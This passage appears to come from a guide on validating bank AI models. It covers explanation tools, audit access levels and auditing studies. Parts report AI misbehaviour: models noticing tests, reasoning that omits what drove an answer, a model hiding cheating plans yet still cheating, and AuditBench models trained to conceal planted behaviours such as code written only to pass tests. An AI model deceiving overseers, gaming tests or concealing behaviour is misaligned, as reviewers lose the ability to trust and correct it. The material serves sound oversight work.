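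More realistic tests can make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that when researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in simulated everyday use, three measures of test awareness came within 2.6 times their levels in real use, far closer than conventional safety tests generally got. Li and colleagues describe one way to build such a test, which is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write it. A bank with a chatbot already has suitable conversations in its logs, which it can use if its privacy rules allow.

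The rule of three has the same weakness, because it assumes that test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will handle. That assumption fails if the model can distinguish test prompts from customer messages. In that case, 300 fault-free answers to a validator's scripted questions put no firm limit on the fault rate with customers. A random sample of 300 live conversations would, but the bank can collect it only after launch, so it has to run a small pilot before full approval.

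## Whether explanation tools reveal how a model decides

Output tests can show that a model misjudges a group of cases, but someone has to choose that group or search for it. Knowing how the model decides would narrow the search. A firm can use an interpretable model, or keep a complex one and use a separate method to explain an output after the model has given it, which is called a post hoc explanation.

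A traditional credit scorecard is interpretable because it adds or subtracts points for each answer on the application, and anyone who reads the card can see every rule for every applicant. A post hoc explanation typically covers one applicant at a time. It has to leave something out, since a complete account would be as complicated as the model, so its value to a reviewer depends on what it omits.

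### A small model with an override

Suppose a simplified version of the lender's model uses only two fields, employer and debt, and predicts these chances of default:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Employer named | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| Employer blank | 3% | 3% |

Debt strongly affects the model's score for applicants who name an employer, but an override removes that effect when the employer field is blank. The lender rejects anyone who scores above 8%. An applicant with high debt and a blank employer field scores 3% and gets the loan. A reviewer who can't see the table uses three common tools to find out why.

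### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs only the ability to send inputs to the model and see the outputs. It works in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, for example with an employer filled in or the debt lowered.
2. Score every copy with the model.
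3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the fields, to those scores.
5. Report the fields that count most in the formula.

LIME chooses the simple formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the model, L measures how far g's scores are from f's, π is the weight on each copy, and Ω penalises a complicated g.

Suppose the copies fall equally into the four cells of the table. If they all count the same, LIME estimates that the blank field lowers this applicant's risk by 3.7 percentage points and high debt raises it by 2.6. If each changed field cuts a copy's weight by three quarters, the figure for debt drops to about 1.0. The true effect of debt on this applicant is zero. Changing a setting of the tool would therefore give the reviewer a different answer about the same model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting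 Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that LIME's creators chose such settings by rule of thumb. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the formula introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

LIME users can check how well the formula fits, and a poor fit is a warning sign. With equal weights, the formula is off by 1.3 points on each of the four scores, which suggests that a weighted sum is the wrong description of this model.

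### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) discuss using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time.

This tool works well for the approved applicant. It shows that no change in debt affects the outcome, but that filling in an employer raises the risk to 9.3% and turns the approval into a rejection, which would lead a reviewer to ask questions.

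However, lenders mostly explain rejections. A rejected applicant with high debt and a named employer might have two counterfactuals, or changes that would have led to approval. One is reducing the debt and the other is leaving the employer field blank. Leaving the field blank takes less effort, but a lender that wants to give customers sensible advice would probably set the tool to ignore that option, which would remove the evidence of the model's fault. Which change counts as "smallest" also depends on how someone chooses to compare a change in debt with a change in employment.

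### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, uses game theory to divide a prediction among the fields as if they were members of a team. It starts with the average prediction for a reference group of applicants, which serves as the prediction when nothing is known about this applicant. It then calculates what the prediction would be with only some of the applicant's fields known, averaging over the reference group for the rest.

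In this example, 20% of the reference group have high debt and 5% left the employer field blank, and the two are unrelated. The predictions, rounded, are:

| What the tool knows about the applicant | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Employer blank | 3% |
| High debt | 9% |
| Both | 3% |

The third figure is 9% because most people with high debt named an employer and score 9.3%, while the few who left the employer blank score 3%.

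A field's contribution depends on when the tool learns about it. If it learns about the blank field first, the prediction falls from 5 to 3, a change of −2, and the debt then adds 0. If it learns about the debt first, the prediction rises from 5 to 9, a change of +4, and the blank field then takes it from 9 to 3, a change of −6. The Shapley value of a field is its average contribution over all possible orders:

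- Blank employer field: (−2 − 6) / 2 = −4
- High debt: (0 + 4) / 2 = +2

Together they account for the whole difference between the average prediction and this one: 5 − 4 + 2 = 3.

For any number of fields, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the value for field i, F is the set of all fields, and v(S) is the prediction when the tool knows only the fields in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out field i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the fields in S come before i. With two fields, both fractions are one half. With 40 fields there are about a trillion sets, so in practice SHAP software approximates.

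Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values divide a prediction among its input fields so that the values add up to the prediction, an absent field gets zero, and a field's value never falls when the model comes to rely on it more. These are good properties, but they don't make the values a complete summary.

This applicant would have scored 3% with no debt or with twice as much. The tool still assigns the debt +2 because its average includes an order in which the debt is added before the blank employer field. A reviewer would naturally misread the +2 as evidence that the debt counted against this applicant in the model's score.

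A model without this override could produce the same explanation. Suppose it predicted 1% given only the blank employer field, 7% given only high debt, and 3% given both. The Shapley values would again be −4 and +2, but debt would add two points whether or not the field was blank. A reviewer can't tell the two models apart from the summary, although in only one of them does debt have no effect on the prediction for people who may have no job.

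SHAP still points the reviewer to the right field. A value of −4 for an unanswered question is odd, and a curious validator would follow it up. But SHAP does not show that the blank field switches off another safeguard.

### Two checks that expose the override

The simplest check is a sensitivity test that varies two fields instead of one. The validator changes the debt with the employer field blank, then again with an employer filled in. The four resulting scores reproduce the table above and show the override.

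An interaction plot does this for many applicants at once. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention one version in a footnote, the individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a line for each applicant showing how the prediction changes as one field varies. As debt varies, the lines climb from 4.1% to 9.3% for applicants who named an employer but stay flat at 3% for those who left the employer field blank. Only one line in twenty is flat, so a plot of the average alone would show a reassuring climb from about 4% to 9%.

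With 40 fields there are 780 pairs, which a computer can examine quickly. Combinations of three fields are harder to examine, as they are in the search for misjudged groups.

### When explanation tools disagree

LIME and SHAP gave different figures for the same applicant, and people who use these tools at work often see such disagreements. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the denial according to one explanation but weighed in favor of approval according to another.

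The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-risk data with seven fields, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the fields in roughly opposite orders for at least several cases. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset with 20 fields, and similar or worse for neural networks compared with logistic regression. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which parts of an image mattered.

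Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A validation report that presents one SHAP chart may therefore reflect the analyst's preference as much as the model.

Disagreement doesn't prove that a tool is broken. In the two-field example, LIME's +2.6 and SHAP's +2 are both correct by their own definitions, because the tools measure slightly different things. Agreement is also weak evidence, because developers can adjust how much the tools disagree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods disagree less. A model trained this way may well be easier to explain, but a validator could no longer treat matching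 explanations as independent confirmation.

### An evaluation on credit models

The best evidence for lenders comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and academics at Stanford. The researchers tested commercial and open-source tools on models trained with real credit-bureau data. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, and regulations discourage listing more than four, so the researchers had each tool list the four features that drove each of 3,000 rejections.

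Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers needed indirect tests. In one, they looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named features. If those features drove the rejection, the model should reject them too. In another, they changed the four features in each applicant's favour and counted how many applicants the model then approved. They also ran both tests with randomly chosen features for comparison.

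These are average results for the complex models, which used hundreds of features. "Raw SHAP" means the tool picked the four features that most raised the predicted risk.

| | Raw SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants whom the model accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Rejected applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Features that two tools of the same type had in common, out of four | 1.8 | 0.3 | |

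Raw SHAP did well on the first test, while LIME barely beat chance. The gap between them was smaller for a logistic regression, at 9% for raw SHAP and 18% for LIME. On the complex models, tools that used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their effect, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the risk, left 15% to 24% of similar applicants accepted. Because such small choices affect the results, a validator who reads "we used SHAP" in a report has to ask how it was used.

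Even two good tools agreed on fewer than half of the four reasons each gave. Much of the disagreement came from closely related features, such as different measures of late payment, and grouping features by type raised the overlap to 2.3 out of four. That may be good enough for a letter to a customer.

The companies did worse when asked for a realistic route to approval within a year, which is similar to a counterfactual. For one complex model, a set of boosted decision trees, the routes needed 62 changes on average and worked for only 36% of applicants. For 88% of applicants, the routes from two tools shared no features.

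The study supports using raw SHAP to find features that are associated with a rejection, but gives much weaker support for using it to approve a model. Blattner and colleagues could not confirm that any tool had found the true causes, and they warn with medium confidence that a short list of drivers can lose information about behaviour in unusual situations. The fault in the lender's model is of this kind. A blank employer field lowers the predicted risk, so it could never appear on a list of features that raised the risk. The lender could send accurate rejection letters for years without mentioning the field in any of them.

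### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can make up for the lack of a known correct explanation by building a fault into a model and checking whether the tools find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained an image model to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it got 97% right on pictures with no animal in them. The explanation methods, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output, highlighted the backgrounds.

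The explanation methods did badly at revealing wrong labels. The team swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures, and the explanations for those pictures looked much the same as those from a model trained on correct labels. In another test, the researchers replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, starting from the layers nearest the output. Several methods still produced almost the same explanations, although the model no longer worked. A validator could use this as an easy check on any explanation tool, by breaking a copy of the model and seeing whether the explanation changes.

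The researchers in those tests knew what they had planted, but a reviewer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to all the images of children before puberty. Other models learned to rely on a stripe pattern or a blurred background. The team counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the associated category, and as sound if the figure was below 10%.

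They tested three kinds of explanation. One marks the influential parts of an image, another measures how much the model relies on a concept that the user names, and the third finds the training examples that most influenced an output. The first two could reveal a visible tag when the user knew to look for it, but they did not reliably reveal the blur even then. When the user didn't know about the signal and looked only at ordinary images, none of the three reliably distinguished the faulty models from the sound ones. The methods that mark parts of an image also highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it. The team's study of 200 users supported these findings.

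*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals after all, and proposes a common measure for comparing them. The planted-fault studies also used images, so their results may not carry over directly to loan applications, where every field has a name and a SHAP chart would list "employer blank" in words. But someone would still have to know about the short form for existing customers to recognize that the pattern is wrong.

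All this assumes an honest developer, and someone who controls a model can also build it so that standard tools give a misleading account.

### The case for models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that firms should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. She reasons that an explanation can't match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches the model in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know which 10% it gets wrong.

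An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without using the same inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin argues that the scores might depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. A compliance officer who checks a lending model for discrimination could likewise wrongly conclude from an explanation that the model uses race, or that it doesn't. Output tests address the separate question of whether a model harms one group more than another.

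Rudin's second argument is that complex models do not have to be more accurate, and she calls the belief that they must be a myth. When data comes in meaningful columns, as in a loan application, and has been carefully prepared, she finds that simple and complex models often don't differ significantly in accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules did about as well on data from a Florida county. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

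An algorithm found the three rules by searching for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. When λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. λ makes the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity explicit, and a committee could choose its value.

The usual defence of complex models is that they predict better on many problems. Lundberg and Lee start from this premise, at least for large modern datasets, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition. She also admits that interpretable models can take a lot of computing and expert time to build, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them. But she argues that in high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than paying analysts to build an interpretable one.

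For lending, I expect the accuracy objection to be weaker than it sounds, but a firm can settle the question by trying.

Rudin's stricter proposal would ban a complex model from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder one would require organisations that introduce a complex model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Reporting this would take a bank little effort and would give the committee a figure to weigh. In the pneumonia study, the readable model slightly outperformed the random forest, so choosing a readable model does not always reduce performance.

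A readable model can still be wrong, as the asthma pattern showed, and the lender's scorecard would also learn to reward a blank employer field. But the scorecard would have a line giving points for the blank field, and a compliance officer with no technical training could question it.

### Language models and their written reasoning

Rudin's remedy won't work for a chatbot that discusses the loan with the customer, because nobody can build a language model that a person could follow line by line. The tools for loan models are also hard to apply directly, since the input is a conversation and not a fixed set of fields. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that a language model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. They also cite Singapore's financial supervisor, which sees a general lack of established methods for explaining generative AI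 outputs.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text an approver reads may leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may not apply to current models, but a bank can repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

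A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This worked much better than checking only its actions and answers, because the reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat. But when the researchers penalised such statements in training, the model learned to leave them out and often still cheated. An approver should therefore take signs of misconduct in the reasoning seriously, treat their absence as only weak evidence of good behaviour, and ask the supplier whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the model's reasoning.

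Interpretability researchers try to examine a model's internal computations directly instead of relying on its written account. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of these computations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was not the method the researchers had traced.

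These methods are still far from routine use in approvals. In the same work, they gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also require access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model seldom has, and a trace of one answer doesn't establish how the model will handle the next customer.

A bank can use both kinds of evidence to decide what to test. Suppose the chatbot's reasoning mentions a customer's age, or reviewers suspect that age matters even when it isn't mentioned. The validator can take a hundred logged conversations, change only the age, and run each version several times to allow for random variation. A consistent difference in the answers would show that age affects them, whatever reasons the chatbot gives.

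## What each level of access lets a reviewer find

A reviewer may suspect that a blank employer field lowers the lender's risk scores. How they can check depends on what the developer or supplier provides, which can range from a short report to the model itself and the data behind it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, a reviewer can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters and the values it computes while producing an output. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

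*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that black-, grey- and white-box access are cumulative, but outside-the-box access is separate from them. A reviewer can therefore have all of a model's parameters without having seen any of its training records.

People also use these names differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the reviewer's own data, as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it at the white-box end. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a firm that has the logs and prompts of a rented model but not its parameters. An approval file should therefore list what the reviewer received as well as the label.

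### Documents only

Compliance officers and committee members mostly work at this level, using documents about the model. They can check whether the proposed use matches the model's stated purpose, whether the inputs include anything the law forbids, and whether the tests covered the kind of customer the product will reach.

Casper and colleagues note that a model card, a high-level summary of a model, is less informative than full records of its training and testing. If the lender's documentation includes a count of missing values, an officer could notice the blank employer fields and ask how they arose, but would have to take the answer on trust.

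### Queries that return only decisions

A reviewer who can submit applications and see whether the model approves them no longer depends on the developer's choice of tests. The reviewer can rerun the reported tests, pick new cases or change one field at a time. But the reviewer still can't see the parts of the system, so a rejection by a separate fraud filter looks the same as a rejection by the credit model.

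A reviewer who sees only decisions also loses most of the information in the scores. In the two-field version of the lender's model, only applicants with a named employer and high debt score above the 8% cut-off, at 9.3%. If the reviewer deletes the employer's name from an application, the decision changes only for applicants with high debt, who make up one in five. The reviewer would need to try 14 random applications for a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection become an approval. If the cut-off were 10%, deleting the name would change no decisions, so the test would not detect the name's effect on the score.

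A fairness check also requires information that no level of access to the model provides. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that a black-box fairness audit assumes the auditor knows what realistic applicants look like and which group each belongs to, and that some measures also require true outcomes. Firms without records of race sometimes estimate it. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), using these estimates systematically shrinks the measured disparities, so an audit can miss a real one.

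### Queries that return scores

With access to the model's scores, the reviewer could notice the fault in the lender's model from a single application, because deleting the employer's name lowers the predicted risk to 3% regardless of the applicant's debt.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many queries this extra information saves. They audited models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and tested whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than five percentage points. The auditor queried the model about one person at a time, updating the evidence for whether the gap was above or within that limit. The audit stopped when the evidence clearly favoured one answer, or after 4,000 queries.

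For a model with a true gap of 9.2 points, the audit took an average of 2,349 queries with decisions only, 2,157 with probabilities and 708 with logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For a model with a gap of 17.2 points, the averages were 191, 94 and 77 queries.

The saving did not appear in every comparison. When the researchers compared only men and women who actually earned over $50,000, the audits with logits often reached no verdict, even for a model that the decision-only audit usually cleared correctly. The audits with probabilities and logits also compare average scores, which can differ between groups even when the decisions don't. A reviewer could use these audits to find a likely problem quickly, then check the model's decisions to confirm it.

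Scores can also help to detect an undisclosed change to a language model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that comparing texts is unreliable for this, because the same model can produce different text on different providers' systems. Log probabilities, which record the likelihood the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, identify a model more reliably, but almost no provider releases them in full. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) studies whether a customer could detect changes by sending the same short prompt each time and checking the top few log probabilities for one piece of output. This is plausible because most modifications affect all of a model's parameters.

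### Access to the parameters

With white-box access, a reviewer can follow the calculation for any applicant. If the lender's model consists of decision trees, the validator can find every branch that uses the blank employer field and confirm that the override applies to all applicants, including those who weren't tested. A reviewer can also use the parameters to calculate how a small change in each input would alter the output, and so search directly for the worst cases.

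*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses white-box access to look for bias in language models. In one task, the models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. The usual black-box test changes the applicant's stated gender and compares the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the difference was under 1%.

For the white-box test, the researchers removed the stated gender from the applications. They then found the pattern of internal values that distinguishes masculine from feminine language and strengthened or weakened it while the model assessed each applicant. This time the model's bad-credit score was 5% higher for men. In a task about criminal trials, a model trained on legal texts showed a racial difference of about 2.5% in the black-box test and 20% in the white-box test.

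The white-box test shows that gender can influence the model's answer, but real applications may not trigger the effect as strongly. When the researchers checked this using inputs with strong indirect signs of gender, the black-box results moved towards the white-box ones. That supports their finding but also suggests that a better black-box test would have caught some of the bias. White-box results also depend on how the tester sets up the test. For the legal model, the racial difference in convictions fell from about 20% to 5% when the researchers derived the pattern from a different set of texts.

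### Training data, code and staff

A reviewer with outside-the-box access can examine where the records came from, how the developer handled missing values, and whether any test cases were also in the training data. Casper and colleagues list data evaluations as impossible with white-box access alone.

At the lender, a validator with the training file would see that borrowers with a blank employer field rarely defaulted, but couldn't tell why from the file alone. The validator would have to compare the application forms or ask the people who designed them. Once someone marks the customers who received the short form, the validator can separate the safe borrowers with blank fields from the risky ones.

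For this fault, the validator can see the effect with queries alone but needs access to the data and the staff to learn the cause. The parameters would confirm how far the effect extends, but a validator who can query the model and call the product team would learn more than one who has only the parameters.

Access to training data can't replace access to the model, though, because models trained on the same data can behave differently. Cen and Alur say access to the training procedure can't replace it either, but reviewing the procedure can expose a bad choice. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. This amplified emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen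 and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test exposes a failure, it gives little indication of which part of the model to repair.

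They also argue that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a failure won't happen. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to please liberal or conservative users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't do this. Showing that the chatbot's internal values contain no information about the user's politics would be stronger evidence. The authors acknowledge that the methods for showing this are imperfect.

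Cen and Alur also think that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, but they treat it as the minimum and think an auditor should add only the access that the question requires. More access brings auditors closer to being able to rebuild the system, so overly broad access could damage a company's competitive position or help someone exploit the system's weaknesses.

They propose that the auditor first define the requirement and then work out what evidence would test it. New York's hiring law concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, so they doubt that an auditor with realistic applicant data needs more than black-box access. An audit of whether a company has removed someone's data from a trained model may need more. They also note that the burden of proof affects how much access companies offer. A company benefits from disclosing as little as possible when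 the auditor has to prove a violation, but it has a reason to give more access when it has to prove its own compliance.

Much of the disagreement seems to depend on the purpose of the audit. Cen and Alur's approach suits requirements that can be stated in advance, such as equal selection rates, while Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when the aim is to find faults nobody has thought of. A lender's approval process has to check stated requirements and look for unforeseen faults. The main drawbacks that Cen and Alur describe arise when a company opens its system to outsiders. A validator who works for the lender doesn't threaten its trade secrets, so there is little reason to limit the validator to black-box access for a model built in-house, as long as the firm protects its customers' data.

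### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied whether white-box access helps people find unknown faults, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model from the same family. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appeared in ordinary conversation. Others were more specific, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code designed only to pass the tests.

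The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and two concealment methods gave the 56 models.

The investigator was another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, or pieces of text, and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The researchers compared ordinary chat alone with chat plus one of 12 extra tools, making 13 set-ups, and ran each 16 times on every target.

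| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs, all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Simple black-box prompting tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor (black-box) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Black-box tools that generate many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

The three best tools used an extra model to write varied prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the results. The most successful one had the target continue plain text, outside the usual chat format. Another had it write the user's next message, and the third had it finish an answer the tool had started. All three count as black-box, but many chat services don't let customers prompt a model in these ways.

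The white-box tools, which read or change the target's internal values, helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. The hardest models were trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training. On these, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

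For some behaviours, white-box tools made a large difference. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. Chat alone exposed this in one of 16 runs. A tool that lists the concepts active inside the model raised the count to eight, and one that describes the model's internal values in words raised it to 14. Two of the prompt generators reached 15.

The ranking may change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more selective form of honesty steering, which intervenes only where the internal values look dishonest, and reports that it doubled the discovery rate on AuditBench.

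There is also some doubt about a smaller companion set of models based on Qwen3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them, and only seven displayed their planted behaviour often enough to meet the study's criteria. An investigator could reasonably miss a behaviour that rarely occurs. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model did.

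### Why investigators missed evidence they had

In many AuditBench runs, a tool surfaced good evidence and the investigator still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had a simple tool for making the target continue plain text, it never called the tool. The automated version reliably exposed certain behaviours, but investigators with the manual version found them only about 15% of the time.

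Other tools distracted investigators. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and investigators pursued these false leads. Investigators who could read summaries from the automated auditor put roughly a third as many questions of their own to the target.

Good evidence didn't help if the investigator couldn't interpret it. For one of the models that cheated on programming problems, a white-box tool picked out concepts related to the input and output formats of programming contests. That was close to the answer, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

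Reviewers of credit models could easily make the same mistakes. A validator who receives the parameters but has two days and no suitable software may learn less than one with a good query script. The prompt generators succeeded partly because they automated the repetitive work. For the lender, the equivalent would be a script that blanks each of the 40 fields in 1,000 applications and lists the largest changes in score. The blank employer field would probably appear near the top, though someone would still have to recognise it as a problem.

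### Evidence from medical models

AuditBench's results are only loosely relevant to credit models and more relevant to a bank's chatbot. The models it tests accept any text and were trained to conceal their behaviour, while the lender's model accepts only 40 fields and had no such training. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

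In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a test much closer to the lender's case. They trained models on stroke patients' records to predict death or disability, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment in the trial. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every copy three times. It could only invent patients and see their predicted risk.

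The AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script the researchers wrote for the three types of flaw found all 24 flaws. The AI missed only the smallest reversal, of an effect of 0.29 in log-odds, and found reversals of effects between 0.44 and 1.75. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). At the lender, leaving the employer field blank lowers a typical prediction from 5% to 3%, or by 0.53 in log-odds. A similar audit should be able to detect an effect of that size.

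Access to the parameters made little difference. The researchers also had the AI write a formula to imitate each of two neural networks. The formulas captured 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores when the AI could see the parameters and 94.7% when it could only send queries. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with simulated clinical networks of up to 38,401 parameters.

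These results are encouraging for a reviewer who has only scores, but the test was easier than a real review. The flaws were mostly large, and the instructions named the three types to look for. The AI also raised many false or trivial alarms. In the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, it listed an average of 17 problems per run. It reported at least one problem in 21 of those runs, and in 11 of the 21 the researchers could not find the first listed problem in the model. A validator would have to check every report with more queries, which a program can do.

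A query audit also can't establish whether a pattern is true of the world. Liu and Yang's AI auditor found 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later. The reversed risk factors were recognisable as errors because doctors already know which factors are dangerous. There is no comparable body of knowledge about blank fields on a loan application. Neither this study nor AuditBench gave the investigator the training data, so neither measured how much access to it would have helped.

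### Which questions need which access

A reviewer can use the table below to decide how much access to ask for. The middle column gives the least access needed to answer each question.

| Question | Least access | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model predict accurately? | Black-box | Representative cases with known outcomes |
| Do approval rates differ between groups? | Black-box | Realistic applicants whose group is known |
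| Does the model rely on an unfair proxy? | Black-box plus applicant data | Group membership, to see which fields are related to it |
| Has information leaked into the training data? | Outside-the-box | The date when staff filled in each field |
| Does a missing value change the score? | Black-box, preferably with scores | Nothing |
| Why are the values missing? | Outside-the-box | Application forms and the staff who designed them |
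| Has the model changed since approval? | Black-box for a credit model, log probabilities for a language model | Saved results from the approved version |

An unfair proxy is a field that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) explains that removing the trait itself isn't enough. A reviewer therefore has to look for other fields strongly related to the trait, and can then query the model to check whether it uses them.

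Data leakage means the model learned from information it won't have when it makes real decisions. For example, the training data might include the number of collection calls to each borrower, which staff recorded after the borrower fell behind. The model would look excellent in tests. By querying it, a reviewer could learn only that it relies on the number of calls, and would need to check the records or ask the staff to find out when the calls took place.

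A lender can check whether a credit model has changed by rerunning 1,000 saved applications every month and comparing the scores. This detects any change that affects those scores, but matching scores don't prove that the model is unchanged. To confirm that, the reviewer has to compare the parameter files.

### Secure ways to give reviewers access

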